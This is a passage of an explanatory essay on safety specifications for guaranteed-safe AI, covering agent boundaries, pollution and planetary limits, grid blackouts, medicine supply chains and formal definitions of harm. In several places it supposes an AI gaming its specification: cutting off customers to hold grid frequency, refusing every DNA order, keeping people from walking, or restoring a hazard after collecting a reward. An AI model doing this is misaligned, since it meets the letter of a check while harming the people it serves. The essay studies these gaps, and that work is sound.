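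People in a room breathe in some of the carbon dioxide that others breathe out. Miyazono asked whether that is acceptable, and then asked the same about small and large amounts of ethanol. Dalrymple answered a related question by saying that providing resources is probably not a violation if they stay within normal "operating conditions" and the person has the usual control over whether to accept them. This distinguishes a drink that someone orders from alcohol that somebody secretly adds to their juice. But it doesn't settle how much is too much, and nobody can decline to breathe. For both substances, someone has to set a limit from evidence about doses and effects, as NIOSH did for noise. The boundary then determines where to measure, while the limit largely determines what counts as a violation.

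Miyazono suspected that naturally emerging boundaries might be enough for preserving life, and suggested that people could choose the other boundaries. An AI system could follow boundaries that the law already protects, such as those of property or a municipality, which would make it easier to deploy. This is sensible, but it makes the specification depend on law and custom, which differ between countries.

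### Who draws the blanket

All of this assumes that the world model contains a Markov blanket around each person. Critics have asked whether such blankets exist in the world or whether the modeller imposes them.

The philosopher Jelle Bruineberg and his co-authors accused Friston's school of confusing a model with the thing it represents. In statistics, a Markov blanket is a property of a network that somebody has drawn to model a complicated situation. Friston's followers often treat it as a physical boundary in the world, such as a cell membrane. But a different choice of variables gives a different network and may put the blanket somewhere else.

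A published reply to Bruineberg accepts that the method doesn't yield a single boundary between an agent and its environment, but argues that nobody should expect a general theory to do so and that the extra assumptions a modeller makes need not be arbitrary. *How to determine the boundaries of the mind* goes further and treats multiple boundaries as a result of the method. Its criteria produce nested boundaries, some of which extend beyond the individual to things in the environment. That may be reasonable in philosophy of mind, but a verifier has to determine whether breaking someone's walking stick counts as an attack on the person, and the answer depends on which of the valid boundaries it uses.

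Markov blankets can also surround things that nobody wants to protect. *Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets* points out that a rock has reasonably clear boundaries, which usually last longer than those of living things. Critch's requirement that the system make decisions would exclude the rock, but requiring only a blanket would not.

*Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets* (2023) presents Sam Eisenstat's argument that movement makes it difficult to draw a Markov blanket around a person. In a model made of fixed points in space and time, a modeller can draw a blanket around an object that stays still or follows a predictable path. But a person turns left or right depending on what they see, so no fixed set of points contains all of the person and nothing else. The modeller could instead include a single variable for the person wherever they go, but would have to identify the person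 without the blanket to do so.

John Wentworth replied that the blanket need not consist of fixed points and can instead consist of quantities such as the temperature at the surface of the skin, wherever the skin is. The post now includes a note acknowledging that the original argument made an unnecessary assumption. However, quantities that move with a person may not fit neatly into a causal network, and Critch needs causal structure to tell inputs from outputs. Wentworth also granted that the simplest version of the theory lacks an account of where the agent is.

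Critch's formulas also depend on the choice of probability distribution over possible histories. One researcher planned to test them on Lenia, a computer simulation in which moving patterns resemble living cells, but gave up. In a world containing only one gliding pattern, many arbitrary divisions show little leakage because so little happens. Including a realistic range of dangers in the distribution would rule out these divisions, but someone would have to decide which dangers are realistic.

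The researcher concluded that boundaries should rest on causal experiments instead. Google DeepMind (2022) had defined agents in this way, as systems that adapt their behaviour when their actions start to influence the world differently. A person would stop pressing a heater's switch if it no longer affected the temperature, whereas a rock would behave the same regardless. Such experiments are easy to run and harm nobody inside a world model, but their results are only as accurate as the model's predictions of how people respond.

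Gunnar Zarncke's *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (December 2025) describes a program that tries to find agents automatically. The program takes unlabelled data from a simulation of simple agents, groups variables that carry information about one another, and tests whether each group has a blanket. Since all real boundaries leak, it accepts a group if the remaining mutual information is below a tolerance, ε. If the tests fail, it tries again with fewer groups.

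The program quickly merged agents that shared resources or interacted. It also treated agents that behaved identically as one agent, even if they were in different places. Both errors would be serious in a safety specification. If a world model merged a couple who share a home and a bank account into one agent, violence between them would happen inside the boundary and would not count as crossing it. Zarncke says that the method cannot yet discover agents in real-world data, and that nobody can observe the insides of humans in the detail it requires.

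Guaranteed-safe AI may not need this kind of discovery. Dalrymple thought that identifying entities with boundaries could be a layer of interpretation on top of the world model. The people who help build the model could then label each person directly. This is a practical answer to the objection that blankets depend on the modeller, because others can inspect the modeller's choices. But it gives up part of the original attraction, which was that people might find the line between a person and their surroundings in nature and not have to argue about where to draw it.

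Even if a specification labels every person correctly, it still needs to treat the dye and the poison differently. In an account of a 2024 workshop on the mathematics of boundaries, Miyazono suggests that researchers had been using one word for both membranes and viability regimes. A membrane separates an agent's body from its environment, and a viability regime separates the states in which the agent does well from those in which it does badly. The needle crosses the membrane with either substance, but only the poison takes the body out of its viability regime. To describe that regime, a specification needs ranges for quantities such as body temperature and blood oxygen. People can stay within those ranges only if the air, water and heat around them stay within ranges too.

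## Limits on the environment and on infrastructure

Bodies stay within their viable ranges only in a suitable environment, which is why Dalrymple wanted clean water and clean air on his list alongside boundaries. An AI system could divert a river to cool a data centre without touching the people downstream. A rule about bodily boundaries would at best detect the harm once they began to dehydrate, whereas a rule requiring a minimum flow in the river would exclude the plan before it started.

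These limits apply to systems that many people share, such as a river or a power grid. One reading covers everyone who depends on the system, so the world model does not have to represent each person's body. But the reading can be within the limit while some of those people are harmed.

### Specifications a sentence long

Dalrymple and colleagues sketch eight uses for guaranteed-safe AI. In one, a "climate agent" designs geoengineering schemes (deliberate, large-scale interventions in the climate). The specification requires a stable climate and a healthy ecosystem, but it gives no time period or measure of ecosystem health. It also gives no temperature, so a climate that settled four degrees warmer than today's would count as stable.

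A temperature cap such as G (warming ≤ 2°C) is easy to write, but a scheme could meet it by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere while carbon dioxide kept building up and acidifying the oceans. The specification would also need a limit on ocean acidity and probably one on rainfall. It would have to cover a period long enough to include what happens if the spraying stops.

Another of the eight examples concerns companies that make DNA to order. The system has to reject sequences that could help someone produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other harmful substances, and accept sequences with beneficial uses. Without the second requirement, the system could satisfy the specification by refusing every order. But many sequences fit both descriptions, since vaccine developers work with genes from dangerous viruses. The example calls for a conservative bound on the risk, but gives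 no figure and does not explain how to treat sequences that fit both.

Elsewhere in the paper, Dalrymple and colleagues mention a more modest version, a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. They include it among the tasks that need no complex specification. If B is a list of forbidden sequences, the condition might be:

G (machine makes x → no 50-letter stretch of x matches an entry in B)

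The length of 50 is only an illustration. A verifier could check whether the machine's software meets this condition for every possible order, because the condition is about strings of letters and needs no model of disease. The proof would not cover a pathogen missing from the list, or a customer who buys 40-letter pieces and joins them. The biologists who compile the list have to decide what is dangerous, which the broader specification leaves open.

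The paper lists critical infrastructure (water supply, power grids, nuclear plants, dams and communications) among its especially important applications, but gives no specification for any of these systems. Its discussion of them is mainly about cyberattacks. A proof that no intruder can log in to a dam's control system would be valuable, but it would not show that the authorised controller will never flood the valley.

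Short examples are reasonable in a position paper, and the paper presents some of its examples as distant ambitions. Fields where regulators and engineers have already chosen the numbers help show what a full specification would involve.

### Three limits for one pollutant

Fine particles, or PM2.5, are airborne particles no more than 2.5 micrometres across, small enough to travel deep into the lungs. Much of this pollution comes from burning fuel. Three authorities have set different limits on the annual average concentration of PM2.5, in micrograms per cubic metre.

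The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends an annual average of no more than 5 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air. Researchers have not found a concentration below which these particles are harmless, so in 2021 the WHO looked for the lowest levels at which studies linked them to extra deaths. It took the studies with the cleanest air and found the concentration in each that only 5% of participants' exposures fell below. These concentrations averaged a little under 5 micrograms. The limit is therefore close to the lowest concentration for which there is good evidence, and particles may still do some harm below it.

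In February 2024, the United States Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lowered its annual limit on fine particles (PM2.5) from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre. American law requires a limit that protects public health with "an adequate margin of safety", and the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that the agency may not consider cost when setting it. In November 2025, under a new administration, the EPA asked a federal appeals court to strike down the limit of 9. A specification that referred only to "the American limit" could therefore change with a court ruling, without new evidence about health effects.

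The European Union will lower its annual limit for fine particulate matter (PM2.5) from 25 to 10 micrograms per cubic metre in 2030, though governments can apply for more time. European legislators may weigh health against cost and feasibility, and the new limit is twice the level the WHO recommends.

A review for the WHO estimated that each additional 10 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air raises deaths from natural causes by about 8%. If that relationship holds at low concentrations, going from the WHO's level of 5 micrograms to the European limit of 10 multiplies these deaths by 1.08^0.5, an increase of about 4%. A city that would have 10,000 such deaths a year at the WHO's level would have roughly 390 more at the European limit.

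An annual average also hides short episodes. In a year with 350 days at 5 micrograms and 15 days of wildfire smoke at 100, the average is 8.9, just within the limit of 9. For this reason all three authorities also have a daily limit.

Such limits are also hard to apply to an AI system. An AI that controls one factory in a city where the average is already 12 cannot bring the city's air down to 9. The designers could count only the factory's own contribution, as Dalrymple did for his system's initial period. But then a hundred factories could each stay within their allowance and together make the air dangerous, unless someone divides a total for the whole city among them.

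### Planetary boundaries

In 2009, Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed nine planetary boundaries, which are limits for the whole Earth on processes such as climate change, species loss and freshwater use. Each process has one or more control variables, measurable quantities that stand in for its condition. For climate change, one is the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air.

The scientists estimate a range in which the risk of serious change rises, and set the boundary at its cautious end. For carbon dioxide, the range is 350 to 450 parts per million, so the boundary is 350. The concentration is now above 420. A designer of a safety specification would also want to choose the cautious end when the threshold is uncertain, since staying below 350 is safe on nearly any estimate within the range.

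In September 2025, the *Planetary Health Check*, an annual assessment led by the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, concluded that humanity had crossed seven of the nine boundaries, most recently the one for ocean acidification. It had not yet crossed the boundaries for thinning of the ozone layer and airborne particles.

The result for particles shows why critics object to global averages. The control variable is the difference in haze between the northern and southern hemispheres, because a large difference can shift monsoon rains. That difference is within its boundary, yet people in Delhi breathe air with more than ten times the WHO's recommended level of fine particles. The control variable may be a good measure of the risk to rainfall, but it does not measure the harm from breathing polluted air.

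The boundary for fresh water had a similar problem. It originally capped worldwide water use at 4,000 cubic kilometres a year, and humanity was well below that. But a worldwide total can miss local shortages, because a surplus in Canada does not help a farmer in Iran. In 2023, Katherine Richardson and colleagues replaced the total with the share of land where river flow or soil moisture has moved outside its pre-industrial range. By that measure, people had crossed the boundary about a century earlier. A system that had provably kept to the old limit would have violated the new one the whole time.

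Some ecologists doubt that every process has a global tipping point. There is good evidence that ice sheets can pass a point of no return, but the loss of forests or species may worsen gradually. In that case, where to set the limit depends on how much loss people will accept.

### Keeping a grid at 50 hertz

Power grids are easier to specify, because engineers know the physics well and measure the important quantities many times a second. The two main quantities, frequency and voltage, are state variables, meaning they describe the system's condition at a particular moment, and each has a permitted range.

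European grids run at a frequency of 50 hertz, or 50 cycles of alternating current per second. Large generators spin in step with it. When customers use more power than the generators supply, the missing energy comes out of the spinning machines, which slow down, and the frequency falls across the whole grid. The rate of the fall is approximately:

hertz per second = 50 × shortfall / (2 × stored energy)

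If the spinning machines store 200,000 megawatt-seconds of energy and a power station producing 1,000 megawatts suddenly fails, the frequency falls by 0.125 hertz every second.

A simple proof can show that a controller keeps a power grid's frequency within limits. In Great Britain, the normal legal range is 49.5 to 50.5 hertz. Suppose the world model assumes that no single failure removes more than 1,000 megawatts and that the grid always has at least 200,000 megawatt-seconds of stored energy. The controller keeps the frequency at or above 49.8 hertz in ordinary operation and can use batteries to replace the lost power within two seconds. In the worst case, the frequency falls by 0.25 hertz and stops at 49.55, inside the legal range.

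The engineers also have to prove that the controller brings the frequency back to 49.8 Hz and restores its reserves before the next failure. If it does, the same argument applies to each later failure, so the frequency never leaves the range. A real proof would use the same reasoning with a more detailed model, and it would cover exactly the failures that model allows.

On 9 August 2019, Great Britain's grid had a failure of the excluded kind. After a lightning strike, an offshore wind farm and a gas-fired power station lost output at nearly the same time, and many small generators disconnected themselves. The grid lost more than 1,800 megawatts of generation, but the operator held only about 1,000 in reserve. When the frequency fell to 48.8 hertz, relays automatically disconnected about 1.1 million customers, who accounted for about 5% of demand. The frequency returned to 50 hertz within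 about five minutes, and all customers had power again in under an hour.

The disconnection was probably the right response, because a further fall in frequency could have shut down more generators and blacked out the country. But the frequency matters to people mainly because it helps keep their electricity on, and the relays protected it by cutting some of them off. A specification that limited only the frequency would allow a controller to do the same whenever that was the easiest way to meet the limit. The specification should therefore also limit how many customers may lose power and for how long, though this would still leave open the choice of which people to cut off.

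Some of the worst disruption was on the railways, where certain trains shut themselves down when the frequency fell below 49 hertz, although they still had electricity. Drivers could not restart all of them, and passengers waited hours for technicians. Neither the frequency nor the number of disconnected customers would have measured this disruption, so the world model would have needed to include how the trains' software reacts.

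### The overvoltage blackout in Spain and Portugal

Frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid, but voltage differs from place to place, so a limit on voltage consists of many limits, one for each point on the network.

Voltage depends heavily on reactive power, which flows back and forth between lines and equipment without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the local voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. When a long line carries little current, it supplies more reactive power than it absorbs, so its voltage tends to rise.

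On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their power in the most severe European blackout in more than 20 years. A panel of 49 experts investigated, and ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, presented the findings in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026). The panel found no single cause. Several weaknesses in controlling voltage combined:

- Operators had successfully damped oscillations in the grid, but their measures left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage.
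- Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was.
- Conventional power stations had to follow a reference level of reactive power at least 75% of the time, and some did not. The rules did not specify how quickly they should respond and imposed no financial penalty.
- Operators switched shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, by hand. About 58% of the capacity was in use at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest.

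Because a solar farm operating this way absorbs reactive power in fixed proportion to its output, a fall in output could push the voltage up. For example, a farm that produces 100 megawatts and absorbs 20 units of reactive power would absorb only 10 units if its output fell to 50 megawatts, and the voltage would rise. The farm would not correct the rise, because its settings don't depend on voltage.

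At 12:32:57, generators around Granada producing 355 megawatts disconnected. Another 727 megawatts disconnected 19 seconds later, and 928 more a second after that. Each loss removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and protection systems disconnected more generators. By 12:33:21, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected too. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

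The loss of generation also lowered the frequency. Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout* reports that it fell to 48 hertz and that the grid's defences began to disconnect customers, much as in Britain. This time, disconnecting them did not prevent a blackout. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), said the defences on its network had activated as planned but could not isolate an incident of this kind. ENTSO-E says they failed because the problem was overvoltage.

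Disconnecting customers reduces demand, which helps when there is too little generation. But it also reduces the current in the lines, which tends to raise the voltage. A Spanish government report went further than ENTSO-E's summary. According to the trade publication Enlit, the government thought the disconnections may have contributed to the surge.

Operators were switching reactors to control voltage until about a minute before the collapse. The automatic last-resort defence, however, acted on frequency, which was the wrong variable for this failure. ENTSO-E recommends updating the defence plans to handle fast changes in voltage.

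Adding voltage to a specification would not have been enough, because a voltage within the permitted range could still be unsafe. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt network, while Portugal allowed 420. ENTSO-E found that Spain's limit left little margin below the level at which generators disconnect. It also notes that the voltage was within the operational range after the measures against oscillations. A controller could therefore have satisfied G (380 ≤ voltage ≤ 435) while the grid was close to collapse.

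A better condition would look one failure ahead. For every plant j that might disconnect, it would require:

voltage at i after losing j < disconnection voltage of i, for every other plant i

If this condition always held, losing one plant could not raise the voltage enough to make another disconnect, and a single failure could not start the cascade. The condition is much closer to being sufficient for safety than a fixed range is, but the calculation has to cover every plant and the network that joins them.

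Such a proof would still depend on knowing the real disconnection settings, another weakness in Spain. Many settings did not match the requirements or the needs of the grid, and Enlit reports that some plants disconnected before the voltage passed the legal limits. Small generators such as rooftop solar also disconnected, and the panel had to estimate how much power they had supplied. Red Eléctrica says it did not have enough information to assess the disconnection of customers on local networks. A world model built from the official rules would have been wrong about these settings and disconnections.

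The model might also have left out this type of failure. The blackout was the first of its kind in Europe, so a model based only on past blackouts would not have included it. There were warnings, however. EPRI, an American electricity research institute, says the voltage on the Spanish system had repeatedly exceeded its limits and that protective equipment had often disconnected generators and customers. Designers who treated these events as evidence about the model, rather than as faults to repair one by one, might have noticed the problem.

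The blackout also started an argument about renewable energy, which Maturana and Blackburn (2026) describe in their news report on the findings. The panel's evidence does not support a simple answer. The wind and solar plants did not control voltage because they ran with a fixed proportion of reactive power, which is a matter of settings and rules. ENTSO-E says the technology for the necessary improvements already exists. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* urges British grid planners to model voltages properly and check that their defence plans are adequate.

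### Medicine supply chains

ARIA originally hoped to produce specifications for working systems of this kind. In its call for applications, ARIA (2024) offered £5.4 million to ten teams and planned a second phase worth £8.4 million, which it later cancelled. One of the teams, from the software company HASH, studies the supply of medicines in a project named SAILS and has published the most detailed account so far of what a specification for such a system might contain.

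HASH's team interviewed more than 80 supply-chain professionals at over 40 companies in 2025 for *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains*. The team built a library of supply-chain processes and worked with the University of Oxford and others to turn them into mathematical models. The report sets out safety criteria for six possible uses of AI.

One use is keeping medicines at the right temperature in transit, which for many is between 2 and 8°C. A reading outside the range is called an excursion, and it does not necessarily spoil the medicine. Staff compare how far and for how long the temperature strayed with what the product can withstand. The range is therefore a cautious proxy for the medicine's condition, which matters because of its effect on patients. Throwing away every shipment after an excursion would be safe for the people who would have received it, but would waste good medicine and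 might leave others without any. HASH cites an estimate that excursions already cost the industry more than $35 billion a year.

The system must never let anyone deliver a product that has failed its assessment or is still waiting for one. This criterion is easy to formalise:

G (delivered → no excursion, or assessed and passed)

A verifier could check this condition with a Petri net, a type of diagram that HASH's *Safeguarded AI for Supply Chains* recommends for modelling supply chains. In a Petri net, tokens move between places according to fixed rules. A token could represent a batch of vaccine, and the places could include "in transit", "awaiting assessment" and "delivered". The verifier would search all possible sequences of moves for one in which a batch has an excursion and then reaches a patient without a successful assessment. If no such sequence exists, the condition holds in the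 model.

The other temperature criteria are harder. One forbids any recommendation that increases the risk of an excursion. Taken literally, it would stop the system from sending a vaccine by a slightly warmer route even if the hospital would otherwise run out. The designers need to decide what to compare the risk with and how large an increase to allow. Another criterion requires the system always to detect excursions correctly, which depends on the thermometers as much as on the AI. A third requires it to meet "overall business and patient needs" when it redirects medicines, without defining those needs or how to rank them.

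Manufacturing is more promising. The system would recommend settings for production equipment, and the criteria are limits on temperature, heating rate, pressure and mixing blade speed. These are ordinary physical quantities, and the manufacturer already knows each machine's safe range. HASH gives no values for these limits, presumably because they depend on the equipment and the product.

The criteria for long-term planning are supposed to prevent both shortages and wasteful investment, but the second requirement reads: "Significant investment is made in increasing supply which is not required." A human reader sees at once that a "not" is missing before "made", but a program that translated the sentence faithfully into logic would require the company to waste money.

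The criteria for responding to disruptions include avoiding disproportionate harm to particular regions or groups of patients. This is a sensible standard of fairness, but the report gives no way to measure it.

The criteria in HASH's report are all in prose, and the report has no formal specification or proof. That is understandable for an exploratory study, and the interviews may be the more valuable contribution. The team found that company records often omit the decisions that determine how a supply chain works, because experienced staff keep that knowledge in their heads.

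In an interview for ARIA's *HASH* (2026), a co-founder of the company says that 99% accuracy is not good enough when a hospital might run out of a drug. His colleague adds that people on the project sometimes found they meant completely different things by "specification". HASH planned trials with large companies for 2026. Ammann's programme may extend a few of the application projects, but in June 2026 the HASH team still described real-world use as its goal for the coming year.

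## Definitions of harm that go beyond physical states

If a hospital runs out of a drug, its patients are equally badly off whether a supply-chain AI sent the last batch elsewhere or the factory burned down. A limit on shortages cannot distinguish the two cases, because it describes only the state of the world, not what caused it.

A limit on injury can make an AI system responsible for accidents it did not cause. Suppose a specification says that no one's injury index, a number calculated from the forces on a body, may exceed a threshold c. If the rule covers everyone in the world model, an unrelated road accident can break it, and no verifier can certify that such accidents will never happen. If the rule covers only people near the system, the system is still responsible for every accident there, including a worker tripping over a shoelace, and a powerful system might comply by preventing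 people from walking around.

A rule against injuries that the system causes avoids this, but it needs a baseline, meaning an outcome or level of welfare to compare with what actually happened. In the initial period of the Open Agency Architecture and later in ARIA's 2024 thesis, Dalrymple's baseline was what would have happened if the system had done nothing.

Comparing total harm with that baseline can still miss people who are harmed. Suppose 50% of patients with a disease would die untreated, but only 20% die with a new treatment. The treatment passes any test that compares these two figures, even if it kills some people who would have recovered without it.

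### A default level of welfare

Philosophers have long disagreed about what it means to harm a particular person, so much that one of them, Ben Bradley, called the concept a "Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing it. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, thought formal models of causation could make the concept usable. Halpern also co-authored the position paper on guaranteed-safe AI, whose Appendix A gives a simplified version of their definition.

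The definition starts from a causal model, a network of variables with equations that calculate each variable from its causes. Setting one variable by hand and recalculating everything downstream shows what would have happened if that variable had been different. The model also needs a utility between 0 and 1 for each outcome, which measures how good the outcome is for the person, and a default utility d, the level that is normal or expected in the situation. An event X = x with outcome o harms the person if both of these conditions hold:

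- u(o) < d, so the outcome is worse than the default.
- There is an alternative x′ such that X = x rather than x′ caused o rather than a better outcome o′, with u(o) < u(o′).

Suppose a treatment leaves a patient at 0.6, and another available treatment would have left them at 0.9, so the second condition holds. If the default is 0.5, the doctor did no harm, because 0.6 is above it, but if the default is 0.8, the doctor harmed the patient, even though the treatment and the outcome are the same.

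Beckers and colleagues give the example of a customer who leaves no tip. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, the natural default is that the waiter gets one, so the customer harms the waiter. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, the same act is harmless. They offer no general recipe for choosing the default, d, and consider this flexibility an advantage. For example, people who disagree about whether euthanasia harms a patient in great pain can frame this as a disagreement over d. That is useful in a debate, but a verifier needs a definite value of d before it can prove anything about harm.

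The default also works as a cut-off. If d is 0.8, an action that takes someone from 0.95 to 0.81 does no harm by this definition, even if the loss was easy to avoid.

The second condition excludes less than it seems to, because a system with thousands of possible actions will nearly always have had one that would have left the person better off. The definition also allows a failure to act to count as a cause. If the default is good health, every illness the system could have prevented therefore counts as a harm it caused. This is much the same problem as with the injury index, except that the definition excludes accidents that no available action could have prevented. Designers can avoid the problem by lowering the default or by restricting which alternatives count.

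### Harms that would have happened anyway

Appendix A uses a simple test of causation, in which one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. The full definition is more complicated because this test fails when a second cause would have produced the same outcome. Beckers and colleagues describe a military drone that has to choose between two neighbouring camps, one of refugees and one of rebels about to kill them. The drone bombs the refugees by mistake. The rebels would have killed them anyway, so by the simple test the bombing did not cause their deaths.

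To fix this, the full definition lets the analyst hold some facts at their actual values while changing the action. The rebels killed no one, because the bomb came first. If the analyst holds that fact fixed, the refugees survive when the drone does not bomb them, so the drone harmed them. This matters for any specification that uses inaction as its baseline, because a simple comparison with inaction would let a system inflict any harm that was about to happen anyway.

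Sometimes the alternative would have been worse. In another of their examples, Bob's self-driving car finds a stationary car ahead on a motorway. Bob needs ten seconds to take over, but the cars would collide in eight, so his car steers into the safety fence and injures him. Bob's utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if his car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the other car. With a default utility of 1, the car harmed Bob. But it did not "strictly" harm him if its only other option was to do nothing, which would have left him at 0.

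Bob objects that he could have swerved around the obstacle if the car had alerted him. If "alert Bob" is added to the model as a third option, and he is right about his driving, the verdict changes to strict harm. The definition shows exactly where Bob and the manufacturer disagree, but does not settle who is right. If a verifier used this definition, its verdict would depend on which options the engineers had included in the world model.

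### A default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare an action with a default action instead of a default level of welfare. Depending on the context, the default might be a placebo, standard clinical practice or doing nothing. In simplified notation, the expected harm of action a is:

h(a) = E[max(0, U_default − U_a)]

U_a is the person's utility after the action, U_default is what the same person's utility would have been after the default action, and E is the average over everything random in the model. The "max" counts only losses, so one patient's recovery cannot cancel another's death. For the patient with a utility of 0.6, the harm is 0.3 if the default is the treatment that would have given 0.9, and zero if the default is no treatment, which would have given 0.2.

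Their main example compares two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. If treatment 2 is equally likely to kill patients whether or not they would have recovered on their own, half of those it kills would have lived without treatment.

| | Recover | Saved by the treatment | Killed but would have recovered |
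|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | – | – |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 30% | 0% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 40% | 10% |

A rule that at most 20% of patients may die permits both treatments, and so does a rule that compares total deaths with the total under no treatment. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically prefer treatment 1. A system could reproduce that preference by maximising U − λh, where λ is the extra weight given to harm. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

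They also prove a theorem about "factual" objectives, which depend only on what happened and not on what would have happened otherwise. They call an action strictly harmful if another action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. Treatment 2 is strictly harmful because treatment 1 meets both conditions. According to the theorem, for any factual objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes will make a strictly harmful action optimal, even if the system retrains after the change. The theorem assumes that there are at least two actions besides the default, and that the best result of each action is better than the worst result of any other. Maximising U − λh with a positive λ never selects a strictly harmful action, because the less harmful alternative would score higher.

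This is an existence proof, so it does not show how likely the damaging change is or how much harm would follow. It also concerns objectives that a system maximises, whereas a physical limit is a constraint. But physical limits are factual in the same sense, and the two treatments show what such a limit can miss.

Penalising risk is no substitute for penalising harm. In one of their examples, Alice invests $80 and expects a return of $100, give or take $100. Her AI assistant can multiply her investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds a certain $10, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies the investment by 20, so a $100 loss becomes $2,000. An assistant that penalises variation never chooses the certain $10, and if it is risk-averse enough, it cancels the investment, because it treats the market's ups and downs as though it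 had caused them. An assistant that penalises harm never reduces Alice's expected return.

Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, so a trial of either treatment would show only that recovery rises from 50% to 80%. That result is consistent with a harm of anywhere from 0% to 20%. The 0% and 10% in the table come from knowing how the treatments work. A cautious verifier without that knowledge would have to assume 20% for both, and might reject the harmless treatment along with the harmful one.

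Richens and colleagues applied their method to the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, using a model of dose and response learned from randomised trials. The default was a dose of zero. The dose that maximised average improvement in symptoms was 19.3 milligrams a day, and penalising harm with λ = 100 reduced this to 17.3. Giving up 0.2% of the benefit halved the expected harm, and giving up 2% removed 90% of it.

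These results come from calculations on a fitted model, not from patients who took the lower doses. The model's utility includes only improvement in symptoms, so "harm" means having worse symptoms than one would have had without the drug, and side effects do not count. Still, the calculation shows that slightly reducing the average benefit can sometimes prevent a large share of the harm.

Beckers and colleagues object that, under this definition, the default action can never be harmful. If the default is to follow clinical guidelines, a doctor who follows them and triggers a rare, severe allergic reaction counts as having done no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that the rival definition classifies some harmless actions as harmful and is too hard to compute except in small models. It could not be applied to the drug model, for example, where the dose can take any value. Beckers and colleagues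 accept that the computation is hard in general, but expect the relevant models to have few variables.

That expectation is reasonable for a dispute about one car crash, but not for a world model of a national power grid. A default action suits a verifier better because the verifier can run both the proposed action and the default through the same model and compare the results. The allergy example is a stronger objection for a court assigning blame afterwards than for a gatekeeper deciding whether a new system would be worse than current practice.

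A limit on contact force needs a number and a way to measure force. Both of these definitions also need a utility for every outcome, a default, and a causal model of what would have happened to the same person otherwise. But they can separate harm the system caused from other misfortunes and count the loss of a life as worse than a broken finger. Dalrymple and colleagues call the default-utility definition an appealing starting point, but say that implementing it in a complex world model would be, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

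### Side effects without utilities

Researchers had earlier tried to limit the damage an AI agent does without specifying what is good for people. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which penalises an agent for making states of the world harder to reach than if it had done nothing. Smashing a vase incurs a penalty because no later action can bring the vase back. In 2019, Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed attainable utility preservation, which penalises actions that change how well the agent could pursue a set of additional goals, compared with doing nothing. These goals can even be random.

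These measures do not require a list of human preferences, but without one they cannot distinguish important changes from trivial ones. Losing a vase and losing a person both make some states unreachable, and a simple count of those states may not show that losing the person is worse.

"Doing nothing" is also hard to define. Suppose an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the agent had never acted, the vase would have broken, so penalizing every difference from that outcome would encourage the agent to collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step removes this incentive. But for a car travelling at speed, doing nothing might mean letting go of the wheel, and almost any steering looks safe by comparison.

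### Learning harm from examples

An AI system could also learn what harm is from data. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues represent harm as a variable H that is 1 if harm occurs and 0 otherwise. The system considers many theories of how the world works, and each theory gives a probability that a proposed action will lead to H = 1. Bayes' rule gives each theory a weight proportional to its initial weight times the probability it assigned to the data.

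The obvious way to estimate the risk is to average over the theories, but the average can be too low if the correct theory is in the minority. The researchers therefore look for a theory that is cautious but still plausible, by multiplying each theory's weight by its probability of harm and choosing the largest product. Suppose there are three theories:

| Theory | Weight | Probability of harm | Product |
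|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1% | 0.006 |
| B | 0.3 | 5% | 0.015 |
| C | 0.1 | 50% | 0.050 |

The average risk is 7.1%. Theory C has the largest product, so the cautious estimate is 50%. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the true probability of harm is no higher than the cautious estimate. The proof assumes that the true theory is on the list and that the observations are independent samples from an unchanging process. The proof does not establish how much data is enough.

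An agent's own choices affect what it observes, so the second assumption usually fails. For that case they prove another bound. The system ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it. It then takes the highest probability of harm among those it has kept. With α = 0.2, it keeps A and B and reports 5%. With α = 0.05, it also keeps C and reports 50%. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, this estimate is never too low at any time, provided that:

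α < δ × initial weight of the true theory

The researchers tested the idea on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined the average reward from each arm, and the agent learned about the list by playing. If any reward exceeded a limit, the machine exploded and the game ended. The limit was roughly the average reward of the best arm, so pursuing high rewards was dangerous. Before each turn, a guardrail blocked any arm whose estimated probability of causing an explosion was above a threshold. Each game lasted at most 25 turns, and they ran 10,000 games for each setting.

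The guardrail blocked almost everything when α was near zero, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was near 1, the guardrail blocked little and the agent often died. At values in between, it performed about as well as averaging over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. When α was large, it usually underestimated the risk of arms that had a 50% chance of exploding.

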